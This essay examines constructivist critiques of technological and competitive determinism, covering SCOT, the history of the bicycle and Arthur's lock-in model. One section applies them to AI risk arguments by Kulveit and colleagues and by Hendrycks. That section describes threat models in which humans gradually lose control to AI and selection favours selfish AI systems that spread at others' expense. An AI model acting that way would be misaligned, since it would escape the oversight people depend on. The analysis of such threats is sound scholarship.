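# Constructivist critiques of technological and competitive determinism

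## What does it mean to say that competition decides which technologies are adopted?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. Competitive determinism is the narrower view that rivalry between firms or states determines which technologies they adopt, because rivals displace those that refuse. Sociologists, historians and economists have argued against the first view for decades, and some of their objections also apply to the second. The dispute now extends to AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm, where several writers argue that rivalry will push companies and governments into handing control to AI even if few people want that.

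### Two claims under one name

MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, which opens a collection on the social shaping of technology, separate two claims that people usually treat as one. The first is a theory of society, which holds that new technology causes social change. Their example is the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup, which let horse and rider charge as a unit, where previously a horseman who swung a sword too hard risked falling off. This way of fighting required armour, war horses and long training, and White argued that feudal society grew up to support the warriors who practised it. The second is a theory of technology, which holds that machines change because science advances or because they follow an inner logic, and that in either case the cause lies outside society. Popular accounts of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components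 on a microchip, often make this second claim.

MacKenzie and Wajcman think technological determinism's theory of society is partly true. Technology does matter to how people live together, but not by simple cause and effect, since the stirrup did not produce feudalism in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. They reject its theory of technology, that technology develops by itself. They draw on the historian Thomas Hughes's study of the German chemical firm I. G. Farben, which went from synthetic ammonia to synthetic wood alcohol and then to gasoline made from coal, each time by combining a substance with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure. Hughes traces this path, which looks like a technology developing by itself, to conditions inside and outside the firm, above all the state's need to do without foreign raw materials in wartime. The American firm Du Pont adopted the processes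 for ammonia and wood alcohol but did not find the step to gasoline a natural one.

Determinism also ranges from hard to soft, and the thirteen essays in *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) cover that range. The course notes *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)* summarise how Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx distinguish the two in the book's introduction. Hard determinism puts the power to cause change in the technology itself, while soft determinism places technology inside a social, economic, political and cultural matrix. A soft determinist can therefore accept nearly everything a historian says about interests and institutions and still think that technology is a strong cause of change.

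The economist Robert Heilbroner was a determinist of this soft kind. *Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner 1967), reprinted in Smith's collection, begins from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill brings the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner thought that technology develops in a fixed order, though he admitted that he had no proof. He argued that inventors often arrive at the same thing at the same time, that technology seldom leaps, and that scientists can say roughly what will be possible decades ahead. He explained this order by two constraints, what an age knows and what it can make. Watt and Boulton, for example, understood their steam engine well before they could get a piston to fit a cylinder.

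Heilbroner argues that a technology determines less about the society that uses it than Marx's remark suggests. The steam-mill required semiskilled or unskilled workers who came to one site and kept to the machine's hours, and managers to supervise them. It did not determine who owned the mill, and the Soviet Union ran much the same machinery as old-fashioned capitalism did. Heilbroner predicted that the computer would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but declined to guess whether it would also bring capitalists or commissars.

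Heilbroner then asked why machines seem to force themselves on people. Although he was a determinist, he attributed much of this compulsion to the market. When market considerations determine whether an invention spreads, its spread feels like an impersonal force, and in the early industrial period laissez-faire ideology kept governments from reducing the harm. He concluded that technological determinism is a problem of a particular epoch, in which technical change is unrestrained and the means of controlling it are still rudimentary.

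### Competition without a logic of machines

Competitive determinism holds that competition, rather than an inner logic of technology, forces people to adopt new technologies. This conclusion allows for inventors who blunder, interest groups that fight over designs, and a ministry that funds research out of vanity. It requires only that once a technology works, somebody adopts it and gains enough to hurt those who do not. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on the slow loss of human influence to AI, quotes MacInnes and colleagues as saying that under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." It also cites Allan Dafoe, who argues that economic and military competition constrains outcomes on the large scale but leaves everyone free, locally and for a time, to make uncompetitive choices.

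Critics of technological determinism concede much of this. MacKenzie and Wajcman write that market competition forces technical change on the enterprises involved, and that war and the threat of war do the same, because those who fall behind expect to be defeated. In their account of Thomas Edison's light bulb, the price of gas helped determine the electrical resistance of the filament. Edison believed that electric light had to cost no more than gas light, and the copper in the wires was a large expense. Thinner wires would save copper but could carry only a smaller current, which could give enough light only if the filament had a high resistance.

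Constructivist critics disagree with competitive determinists about what the competition consists of. Firms base their calculations on costs, and costs depend on how a society is organized. If employers pay women less than men, for instance, a machine that replaces men's work pays for itself sooner than one that replaces women's. The critics conclude that economic shaping is a form of social shaping.

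This changes what counts as evidence. Showing that a machine might well have turned out differently challenges technological determinism, but not competitive determinism. To test the latter, a historian has to look at holdouts, the firms or states that decline a technology their rivals adopt, and find out whether they failed and why. The cause matters because selection pressure, meaning whatever makes some technologies or organisations spread and others shrink, includes law and taste as well as profit and war. A holdout that failed because its rivals were subsidised did lose a competition, but a legislature partly decided the outcome.

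The opposing view, constructivism, is that social groups with differing interests settle a technology's design, meaning and adoption. Its best-known programme is the social construction of technology (SCOT). Researchers in this tradition look first for interpretive flexibility, which means that different groups see different problems and uses in the same artefact, so its design is open. They then look for closure, the point at which the disagreement ends and people take one form for granted. The personal computer illustrates the general approach well. In Paul Ceruzzi's history, which MacKenzie and Wajcman include in their collection, members of the 1960s and 1970s counterculture wanted to free computing from the military and the corporations, hobbyists wanted a machine to play with, and earlier work on shared mainframes supplied tools such as the BASIC programming language. No one group dictated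 the result. According to the publisher's description of Smith, historians who have closely studied the origins of technologies generally agree that technologies are social products and open to democratic control.

That finding is strong evidence about origins and design, but it is weaker evidence against competitive determinism, because Ceruzzi's history does not show whether an ordinary company could have kept refusing computers after its competitors had bought them.

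### Using AI and delegating control to it

The claim about AI is easy to overstate because "adoption" can mean either using AI as an aid or delegating control to it. Delegating control means letting an AI system decide and act without a person who can in practice review, correct or stop it. A bank whose loan officers read an AI's assessment and then decide is using AI as an aid. If the system approves the loans and one employee nominally signs off several thousand of them a day, the bank has delegated control.

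The claim depends mostly on the words "in practice", which are hard to apply in borderline cases. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who formally keep all their current powers but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Whether those politicians have delegated control depends on whether they could still notice a bad answer and overrule it. The same paper lists how to distinguish helpful augmentation from the displacement of human influence as an open research question, so there is no agreed way to measure the predicted displacement.

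The number of firms that have bought AI tools is poor evidence that firms are delegating decisions to AI, because they could face overwhelming pressure to use AI but only weak pressure to remove the person in charge.

It is nevertheless easy to imagine one gradually leading to the other, as in a hypothetical example from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). A company's AI produces targeted advertisements from detailed human instructions. After a year of good results, the company just tells it to design a new campaign based on past successes. People stop checking its work carefully because month after month they find nothing to correct. Later the company gives the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, since its plans need them. Nobody in the example ever decides to give up control as such.

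### The rivalry argument

Put as strictly as possible, the case that rivalry will force firms and states to delegate control has four steps.

1. Delegating control to AI gives a firm or state an advantage.
2. Rivals punish those who hold back, so that holdouts must follow or disappear.
3. No arrangement that keeps human oversight competes as well.
4. Nobody can change the rules of competition in time.

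If all four hold, firms and states will hand control to AI whatever they would have preferred.

Steps 1 and 3 make different comparisons. Evidence that an autonomous purchasing system beats a department of clerks supports step 1. Step 3 requires evidence that the system also beats the same department when it has the same AI and a person who can still say no. Let *d* be the return to an organisation that delegates, *h* the return to its best supervised rival, and *s* the shortfall that the rival can bear before it has to delegate too. Rivalry forces delegation only if *d* − *h* is greater than *s*. Step 3 is the claim that *d* − *h* is positive, and step 2 is the claim that *s* is small enough for the gap to matter. Taxes, liability law, licences and treaties can change all three quantities, and step 4 is the claim that nobody will change them enough before the supervised organisations are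 gone.

The conclusion follows only if all four steps hold. If step 1 is false, delegating to AI gives a business no advantage over its rivals. If the advantage is real but step 2 is false, businesses that don't delegate earn somewhat less but survive, as those with loyal customers or patient owners may do. If step 3 is false, competition will drive everyone to use AI but leave people in charge of it, a very different future from the one the argument predicts. If step 4 is false, governments can forbid delegation or tax away the profits from it while people are still in charge and able to comply.

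The former Soviet Union is a useful test of step 4. According to MacKenzie and Wajcman, state officials set prices and rewarded managers for the quantity their plants produced in the current quarter, so a manager who retooled for a new product took a risk for little reward. Reforms in 1965 tied rewards more closely to profit but left the price system mostly alone. The best profits therefore came from old products that had become cheap to make, and innovation slowed further. The rules of the economy had removed much of the pressure to innovate, but MacKenzie and Wajcman add that the consequences contributed to the eventual collapse of the Soviet system. A competitive determinist will say that the Soviet Union still had to compete with other states after suspending competition between its factories, and that this competition helped bring it down. Defeating step 4 therefore seems to require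 changing the rules at the level where competition is strongest.

The argument is also weaker than it sounds, because all four steps must hold. A person who gives each step a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a probability of about 0.41. Refuting the argument would remove the reason to think that competition forces people to give up control, but it would not guarantee that they keep it. Managers might delegate out of enthusiasm or laziness, or because a consultant told them to, even without pressure from rivals.

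### Two AI texts that make the argument

Appeals to racing are common in writing on AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, lists competitive pressure among the amplifiers that make every other risk more likely and more severe. Two texts go further and present rivalry as the force that drives the whole course of events.

Kulveit and colleagues start from a claim about dependence. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, they argue, partly because they cannot run without people: workers earn the wages that they later spend, governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs human police. As AI takes over these roles, the need to keep people content weakens, and institutions drift. In a milder version people stay comfortable and lose their say; in the extreme version they struggle to obtain necessities and may die out.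 Those outcomes lie well beyond the rivalry argument, which stops at delegation, but the paper relies on the rivalry argument to get there. (Critics dispute the framing: Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls the account technologically deterministic and faults it for neglecting collective agency.)

In support of step 1, the paper argues that AI systems can work without fatigue and that an owner can copy them for the price of computing power. It also predicts that they will make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. Governments would gain too, from cheaper administration and from officials who form no power base of their own. These are plausible forecasts, but the paper includes no measurement of how much a firm gains by removing the human from the decision.

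The paper gives less support for step 2. It says that companies that maintain strict oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps to the point of becoming uncompetitive, and that states that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation might fall behind those that give AI more power. It does not estimate how long a holdout can last. Yet its executive summary drops the hedges and states that those who resist will eventually lose their place to those who do not.

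Kulveit and colleagues treat step 3 briefly, and their argument does not quite address it. They argue that close oversight of AI labour may prove ineffective because the work will be too fast, large and complex for people to follow. That is a reason to think oversight would fail once organisations run AI at that scale. But step 3 depends on whether an organisation that kept its AI work at a scale people could follow would lose to one that did not. The paper's proposed remedies include AI delegates that would represent people's interests while keeping up with the competition, and a requirement that AI outputs be understandable to humans. If either worked well, step 3 would be false.

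The paper's most developed arguments concern step 4. It argues that the state can't be relied on to restrain the market, or culture to restrain the state, because influence runs both ways. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway both policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a problem in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the state, while the state no longer depends on their taxes and so loses one reason to listen to them. Rules that limit AI also give up some of its value, and the more value they give up, the stronger the incentive to evade them. If one country holds back alone, the most powerful economies may belong to states whose populations have lost the most influence. According to the paper, limits on AI will therefore probably serve mostly as stopgaps. It still does not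 treat step 4 as settled, since its conclusion states that intervention is currently possible.

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, drew much the same conclusion from evolutionary theory two years earlier. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three requirements, which are known as the Lewontin conditions. Hendrycks infers that selection will shape AI systems and favour selfish ones, by which he means systems that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

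The inference asks a lot of the three conditions. He supports them with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes in a population, which in its usual form reads

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

When the equation is applied to firms, *z* is the share of decisions a firm leaves to AI, *w* is how fast the firm grows, and a bar over a letter marks the average. The covariance term measures selection itself, and is positive if firms that delegate more also grow more. The other term covers changes inside firms, such as imitation, fashion or obedience to a new law. The equation holds whatever the signs of the two terms. If courts made companies pay heavily for every mistake of an unsupervised system, the covariance could turn negative, and AI would still satisfy the Lewontin conditions. Those conditions establish that selection occurs, but not whether it favors delegation.

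So the four steps need support from elsewhere in his paper. Hendrycks gives plenty for step 1. He notes that microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so one second of human thought would correspond to about eleven days of machine thought, and that AI systems can copy themselves and learn across fields. He also gives a historical account of the erosion of safety. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, AlphaZero taught itself and played far better, and large language models acquired abilities their developers had not foreseen. At each stage, he argues, developers gave up transparency and control in exchange for performance. This is evidence that competition can make systems harder to understand, but it does not show how much authority their owners will then hand to them.

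Step 2 appears in a scenario he calls hypothetical and speculative, in which companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted". Step 3 is closer to an assumption, because in the same scenario firms drop oversight to be more efficient, and no competitor tries a cheaper form of oversight instead.

Hendrycks's military example shows the assumption most clearly. Leaders at war estimate a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they grant them more autonomy, and a 100% chance of losing the war if they refuse while the enemy does not. If autonomy otherwise brings victory, the gamble makes sense whenever losing control would be less than ten times as bad as defeat. Hendrycks observes that people fighting a war often regard defeat as the end of everything, and some would surely take the bet. But the 100% estimate already depends on steps 1, 2 and 3. If supervised weapons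 gave the same leaders a fair chance of winning, they would be under far less pressure to delegate.

He leaves step 4 more open than Kulveit and colleagues do. He writes that unprecedented global and economic coordination could prevent the competitive struggle and so thwart selection, and he discusses regulation and other institutions as possible means. He is doubtful because of familiar collective-action problems, including overfishing, carbon emissions and the Cold War practice of keeping nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert.

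## How do social groups shape what a technology becomes?

Constructivists studying how groups with differing interests settle a design most often use the method of the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) took the method's main rule from the sociology of science, where researchers had begun to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. These researchers would not attribute belief in X-rays to the existence of X-rays while attributing belief in N-rays, which do not exist, to physicists' loyalties. For machines, the rule means that a historian has to explain how people came to agree that the modern bicycle worked better than its rivals, and cannot explain its success by saying that it did.

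### How a SCOT study proceeds

The researcher begins by identifying the relevant social groups. Pinch and Bijker define such a group as one whose members all attach the same set of meanings to the artefact. An army, a company or an unorganised crowd can qualify, and so can people who hate the artefact. If members see it differently, the researcher splits the group. In a later book, *Of Bicycles, Bakelites, and Bulbs* (1995), Bijker recommended finding the groups by "rolling a snowball". The researcher asks a few participants which groups matter, then puts the same question to the people they name, to build up the full list.

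The researcher then looks for interpretive flexibility by listing the problems each group sees in the artefact and the solutions it would accept. In this approach, something counts as a problem only if some group sees it as one.

Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, describe two ways Pinch and Bijker thought a dispute over a design could end, or reach closure. In rhetorical closure, somebody declares that the problem is gone and the groups concerned accept this. In closure by redefinition, people come to see the unchanged design as the answer to a different problem. Either way, design work stops because the groups agree that the machine works for them, without needing a neutral test to confirm it.

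Finally, the researcher relates the dispute to the wider culture and politics that shape what groups want and how much influence they have. Pinch and Bijker did little with this step in 1984, and most of their critics focused on it.

### The bicycle

The best-known bicycle of the 1870s and early 1880s was the Ordinary, later called the penny-farthing, which had a very large front wheel and a small rear one. Its typical riders were athletic young men with money, who used it for sport and cared about speed. According to Bijker's account, which Norcliffe summarises in *The Rise of the Coventry Bicycle Industry*, these men valued the bicycle as "macho", while older riders and women saw it as unsafe.

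Concern for their reputations also kept Victorian women off the high-wheeler, which required a posture that people thought masculine and revealing. In 1885 a magazine's advice column told a young woman that "the mere fact of riding a bicycle is not in itself sinful", and that riding one to church on a Sunday might be excusable if she had no other way to get there. Pinch and Bijker therefore treat women cyclists as a separate group.

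These social groups also include opponents of cycling. The Rev. L. Meadows White, who wrote a book about touring on wheels, reported that people had thrown stones at him, thrust sticks into his wheels and hurled caps into the machinery, especially when he passed through a village just after school had closed.

Manufacturers and inventors tried several ways to reduce the danger of falling. Some modified the high-wheeler, producing the Xtraordinary (1878), the Facile (1879) and the Club Safety (1885). Henry Lawson designed a chain-driven machine, the Bicyclette, in 1879. Conventional histories treat Lawson's machine as the ancestor of the modern bicycle and the modified high-wheelers as amusing mistakes. Pinch and Bijker point out that the Bicyclette failed commercially, while some of the supposed mistakes went on sale. Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, asks how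 people came to see one of many machines with an equal claim to the name "bicycle" as *the* bicycle and abandon the rest.

Different groups disagreed about the value of the air tyre. John Boyd Dunlop, a veterinary surgeon in Belfast, patented his in 1888. According to Online Bicycle Museum's *Patent Wars*, he had been experimenting with his young son's tricycle. Keel (2016) summarises the reactions in the course notes *The Social Construction of Technology*. Dunlop considered the tyre the best cure for vibration, a nuisance on low-wheeled bicycles that other designers tried to cure with springs in the frame. Sporting cyclists did not worry about vibration. Many people found the tyre ugly, engineers found it awkward, and some riders thought it dangerous because it could slip sideways.

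Then cyclists began to win races on air tyres. On 18 May 1889 Willie Hume, the captain of a Belfast cycling club and one of Dunlop's first customers, won all four events at a meeting. The sportsmen still did not care about vibration, but they accepted the tyre as a way to go faster. This is the standard example of closure by redefinition. Rhetorical closure also played a part, because makers advertised their machines' safety and so encouraged buyers to regard the danger as dealt with. Keel dates the end of the process to 1898, after 19 years, when cyclists took for granted a bicycle with low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

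### Selection by whom?

A competition helped to settle this case, although constructivists sometimes cite it against the idea that competition selects technologies. Pinch and Bijker themselves describe development as an alternation of variation and selection, and they ask why some variants "die" while others "survive". They reject the single line of progress that a historian can draw afterwards by leaving out the variants that failed. Allan Dafoe, a theorist of competition between states, later explicitly combined their approach with selection.

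Their contribution is an account of who does the selecting. A simple formula makes the point clearer. Suppose that group *i* has a share *p* of all the money that people spend on bicycles, and that it gives design *d* a score *v*. If makers build what sells, the design with the highest total

S(d) = Σ pᵢ vᵢ(d)

will spread. The following scores are invented, with two groups marking each design out of ten.

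| Design | Sportsmen | Cautious riders | Total if sportsmen have 80% of the money | Total if each group has half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-wheeler | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Low wheels, solid tyres | 5 | 7 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Low wheels, air tyres | 10 | 7 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

Before the air tyre arrives, the winning design depends on how much each group spends. The high-wheeler wins if sportsmen do most of the buying, but loses if the two groups spend equally. After the air tyre arrives, the low-wheeled bicycle wins however the spending is divided, because each group prefers it by its own standard. So the claim that the best design depends on who is judging holds only when the groups prefer different designs.

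Nobody negotiated the result of Hume's races, as a competitive determinist can fairly object, but people did decide what kind of race to hold and how much its result should matter to bicycle buyers. Races differed a great deal. In 1891 a French newspaper, *Le Petit Journal*, organised a 1,200-kilometre race from Paris to Brest and back, and presented it as a test of the machine's reliability as well as of the rider. A tyre that excelled over a few laps of a track could still do badly there.

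American bicycles show what can happen when racing has too much influence on design. According to an essay on the Cycle Publishing website, the popular cycling author Maria Ward told her readers that these bicycles had evolved on the race-track. They had high gears, hard saddles, minimal brakes, and no mudguards or luggage racks. The essay argues that this design suited the changing market poorly and probably explains the early failure of the American bicycle. Cars can't explain it, since Americans gave up cycling more than twenty years before cars became common. If the essay is right, competition between racers produced a machine that most other people did not want to keep riding.

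Keeping solid tyres also hurt some riders much more than others. Racers who kept them lost to Hume, while people who rode to work had no rivals to beat and only had a rougher journey. The British championships fell between these cases because they had separate events for high-wheelers and for the new low-wheeled "safety" bicycles, so high-wheelers did not have to beat the faster machines to win a title. In 1890 R. J. Mecredy won every safety title on air tyres, while another rider won all the high-wheeler titles. Riders still left the high-wheeler events. Hardly anyone contested them in 1892, and the organisers abandoned them in 1893.

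### The groups without a say

The political theorist Langdon Winner published the most famous critique of SCOT, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, in 1993. He argued that its practitioners explain where technologies come from but neglect what the technologies do to people. He said they study the groups that took part in a design but overlook the people who had no voice and had to live with the result, as well as the options that nobody powerful put forward. He also objected that they decline to judge whether one outcome was better than another.

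Constructivists had at least partial answers. On consequences, Ronald Kline and Pinch's 1996 study of the car in rural America followed the technology well after it left the factory and showed that users also changed it. Some people at first saw the car as a "devil wagon" that threatened their way of life. Farm men then adapted cars as mobile sources of power. Women drove cars but had little part in redesigning them, since people regarded men as the technical experts.

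In *Do not despair*, Bijker (1990) refused to let constructivism keep him "mute" on moral questions for the rest of his scientific life, though he expected to find solutions in particular cases rather than in a general theory. Feenberg's *Critical Constructivism* went further by combining the study of specific designs with a political critique of technological society. His approach shows that a constructivist can take sides, but his conviction comes from his political philosophy, not from Pinch and Bijker's method.

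The objection about excluded groups is harder to answer, because it concerns how researchers find their groups. A snowball sample that starts with participants will reach the people they think worth mentioning. Klein and Kleinman note that it may miss people who were kept out, and the reasons for their absence. Labourers, for example, could not afford some of the first bicycles, so makers had little reason to consider what labourers wanted.

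Klein and Kleinman mainly object that SCOT does not explain why one group gets its way. Bijker's diagrams place the groups around the artefact as though all had equal influence, and he often reports that a group succeeded or a consensus formed but seldom explains why. Klein and Kleinman cite his own study of fluorescent lighting, in which lamp manufacturers and electricity companies settled on a high-intensity lamp that kept up sales of both bulbs and electricity. The rival high-efficiency lamp would have let households buy less electricity. Bijker mentions that nobody informed the public, and that the manufacturers knew they could not promote lighting without the electricity companies' help. For Klein and Kleinman, these two facts explain most of the outcome, because a few organised companies could bargain in private, the manufacturers depended on the electricity companies, and millions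 of scattered customers took no part.

Pinch and Bijker conceded some of this over time. An earlier critic, Stewart Russell, had wanted them to make more use of Marxist work on labour and power. Pinch and Bijker (1986), in *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology*, replied that they had no serious disagreement with his general approach but had chosen to review studies that looked closely at the technology itself. Ten years later Pinch wrote that critics of SCOT's neglect of power "have a point", but he attributed the neglect to the early studies' focus on design, not to the approach itself. Bijker meanwhile added the idea of a technological frame, the set of goals, theories, rules of thumb and tests that guides how a group thinks about an artefact. Klein and Kleinman welcome this as a first step but still want to know why a particular group's thinking prevails.

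Klein and Kleinman also point out that Kline and Pinch break SCOT's own rule. Kline and Pinch wrote that the rural movement against cars failed because the car's advantages became all too clear, but a constructivist is supposed to explain how people came to see those advantages. Klein and Kleinman would look at the movement's money and organisation, the car industry's advertising and the falling price of cars. Their criticism seems right, although their article mostly proposes concepts and leaves others to do the research that would test them.

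Klein and Kleinman's correction lends some support to competitive determinism. They define social structures as "rules of play" that distribute resources and that people encounter as external constraints. A market that bankrupts slow adopters fits this definition well. A structural study can account for such a market, but a SCOT study that shows only how groups interpret a machine cannot. Klein and Kleinman add, however, that people also construct these rules, so a legislature may be able to change a constraint that no single firm can escape.

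### Is the history of the bicycle accurate?

Nick Clayton, who convened the first International Cycling History Conference in 1990, challenged the history of the safety bicycle that Pinch and Bijker had based their case on, and with it the usefulness of SCOT. Bijker and Pinch published a defence of the approach in 2002, one of several recorded in the literature review *SCOT* (2005). By then, the bicycle had become the standard example of their method.

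There were good reasons to distrust the older histories of the bicycle. *Bicycle Histories, they have a past, but do they have a future?* (2016), a review of recent books, explains that few writers on bicycles had trained as historians and that they tended to copy one another, so claims gained credibility through repetition. Serious checking began only in about the mid-1980s, shortly after Pinch and Bijker's paper appeared. Pinch and Bijker's diagram of the traditional view of bicycle development includes machines by Kirkpatrick Macmillan and Guilmet. The review finds no convincing evidence for Macmillan's bicycle and considers the chain-driven machine associated with Guilmet a probable fake.

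Those two errors matter little because Pinch and Bijker drew the diagram to criticise the view it illustrates. A mistake about the air tyre would matter much more. The racing results support the claim that air tyres quickly proved faster, but they do not show why ordinary cyclists bought them. The races may have impressed some buyers, and others may have wanted a softer ride, as Dunlop intended. Sales records or letters from buyers could help separate the two motives. The first big wins came within about a year of the patent, so any period of general resistance was short.

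Other historians accept most of this account but doubt its claims about closure. Norcliffe argues that closure may never happen, because bicycles have quite different meanings in China and the United States. He also thinks that SCOT understates the role of inventors, who usually matter most in an industry's early years. Cox (2018), in *Rethinking Bicycle Histories*, complains that popular writers have taken the "stabilisation" of the safety bicycle to mean that nothing important happened to bicycles afterwards. He does not think that Pinch and Bijker intended this, and the mountain bikes Rosen describes, which makers redesigned continually, are a clear counterexample. It is safer to treat closure as a pause in a particular dispute, though the cost of switching to another design can make the pause very long.

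### The losing side

The method is most useful for examining steps 1 and 3 of the rivalry argument. Step 1 is the claim that delegating control to AI brings an advantage, and the bicycle case shows why it matters who judges what counts as an advantage. A bank that lets an AI system decide on loans may please its shareholders by lowering costs but anger applicants who want a person to hear their appeal. A competitive determinist will reply that the applicants' opinion matters only if they can take their business elsewhere. This reply is fair, and it makes the distribution of power among groups more important than the variety of meanings they give a technology.

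According to step 3, no supervised arrangement competes as well. The air tyre is an encouraging precedent, because it let a lower, safer bicycle win on speed, which was what the sportsmen cared about. An apparent trade-off between safety and performance can therefore disappear when somebody invents the right component. If AI developers have not yet settled how people should supervise it, the poor performance of today's supervised systems is weak evidence about later ones. But this is a single case, and Dunlop was trying to reduce vibration, not to make bicycles faster. Nothing in SCOT guarantees that a similar invention will appear for AI, or that it will appear before firms have committed to doing without supervision.

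The structural critics are more useful on step 4, the claim that nobody can change the rules of competition in time. Klein and Kleinman observe that the state can strongly shape a technology when it is the only customer, as it often is for weapons, and that it also influences designs through grants and standards. An army could therefore refuse to buy an AI weapon that lacks a working human veto, whatever its suppliers preferred, but it would still have to worry about other states' armies.

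SCOT has least to contribute on step 2, the claim that rivals punish holdouts. Pinch and Bijker explain why a design loses but say much less about what happens to the people who backed it. A racer lost a race, while a manufacturer could go bankrupt. Norcliffe's history of Coventry, the English city that became the world's largest centre of bicycle manufacture by 1880, illustrates the harsher consequences. In the 1860s the city's watchmakers still worked as artisans, and mass-produced watches from Switzerland and America were destroying their trade. A study could accurately describe what a handmade watch meant to its maker and its owner without showing how long the workshop would stay open.

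Coventry did better than its watchmakers. Local promoters offered premises and £2,000 to a new sewing-machine company, which began making bicycles after an order arrived from Paris. By 1880 the city had 14 cycle makers, which probably employed 2,400 to 4,000 people.

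## Can competition lock in an accidental or inferior choice?

People can choose a design for reasons that later stop applying and still keep it. Economists study this as path dependence, in which early events, including small or accidental ones, shape later outcomes. In the extreme case it leads to lock-in, a state in which switching to another technology no longer benefits any single adopter. Lock-in matters to competitive determinism because it can happen in an open market where every buyer chooses sensibly. If it is common, a technology's victory over its rivals is poor evidence that it was better.

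### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the model that most of this debate refers to. He gave an early version in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published the final one in 1989. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, counts more than 13,000 citations of the 1989 article.

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, whenever their old machines wear out, so they cannot wait to see which technology does better. Each buyer chooses the technology that gives them the higher return at that moment and keeps it. Half the buyers, the R-type, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-type, prefer B. Nobody can predict the order in which they arrive, and this order represents the small events that a historian might call accidents.

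Both technologies improve with use, so each person who adopts one makes it more attractive to the next buyer. If *m* people have already adopted A and *n* have adopted B, the payoffs are as follows.

| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Natural preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-type | a + r·m | b + r·n | a is larger than b |
| S-type | a′ + s·m | b′ + s·n | b′ is larger than a′ |

Here *r* and *s* are the amounts that each earlier adopter adds. An S-type buyer abandons B when A's lead outweighs the buyer's own preference, which happens when

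m − n > (b′ − a′)/s.

An R-type buyer likewise abandons A when n − m > (a − b)/r. Past either threshold, both types choose the same technology, so each new buyer adds to its lead and the market is locked in.

Suppose that each type prefers its own technology by 10 and that each earlier adopter adds 1. As long as neither technology leads by more than 10, buyers follow their natural preferences, and the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. At a lead of 11, even a buyer who prefers the other technology does better by joining the majority. Let T(d) be the average number of arrivals still to come before lock-in when A leads by *d*. One more buyer arrives and the lead rises or falls, so

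T(d) = 1 + ½T(d + 1) + ½T(d − 1),

with T equal to zero at 11 and −11. The solution is T(d) = 121 − d². A market that starts level therefore locks in after 121 arrivals on average. (This supposes that a buyer who faces a tie keeps to the natural preference. If such buyers toss a coin instead, as in the online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the average falls to about 108.)

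The chance that A wins from a lead of *d* is (11 + d)/22. The first buyer therefore moves A's chances only from 50% to about 55%, and a lead of 5 raises them to about 73%. The outcome in this model depends on history, but usually on many small events that happen to favor the same side, so a historian looking for one decisive accident will probably not find it.

Lock-in also depends on how fast the payoffs rise. If each earlier adopter adds 5 to the payoff instead of 1, a lead of 3 is enough for lock-in, which takes nine arrivals on average. If each adds 0.1, lock-in takes a lead of 101 and about 10,200 arrivals. If adoption adds nothing, buyers keep following their own preferences and the market drifts towards an even split. Some technologies become less attractive as they spread, as hydroelectric power does when the best dam sites run out, and these tend to share the market with others.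 Arthur says two technologies can also coexist if the gains from adoption eventually level off.

### How large an advantage can a lead overcome?

Neither technology is better overall in the worked case, since half the buyers prefer each. Now suppose every buyer prefers A by 50. If both technologies start with no adopters, every buyer chooses A, whatever order the buyers arrive in. B survives only if it starts more than 50 adopters ahead. Chance cannot produce that lead, because nobody would choose B without it, so B must have arrived before A or been subsidised.

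In one intermediate case, R-types prefer A by 20 and S-types prefer B by only 10. B then needs a lead of 21 to win while A needs 11, so A wins about 66% of the time. Path dependence therefore decides between near-equals and rarely overcomes a large advantage. It sometimes can, because a lead of 50 is small in a market of millions, and a technology that arrives ten years before a better one may easily have that lead.

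The competition between the Betamax and VHS video recorder formats is a good test of whether competition can lock in an inferior choice, because Arthur and others cited it as a possible victory for the worse technology. Liebowitz and Margolis give a different account in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA introduced VHS machines in the summer of 1977 at about the same price. The VHS machines could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax, and outsold it within months. By the middle of 1979, VHS led by more than two to one in the United States. *Consumer Reports* compared the picture quality four times and found VHS better twice, Betamax better once and no difference once. Buyers' preference for longer recording time was enough to overcome Betamax's two-year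 lead, though most of the market's growth was still to come.

In another of Arthur's examples, the better technology loses without any accident. The first adopter receives 10 from A and 4 from B, but B's payoff rises faster and would pass A's after thirty adoptions. Buyers who look only at the current payoff always choose A, so nobody discovers how good B could have become.

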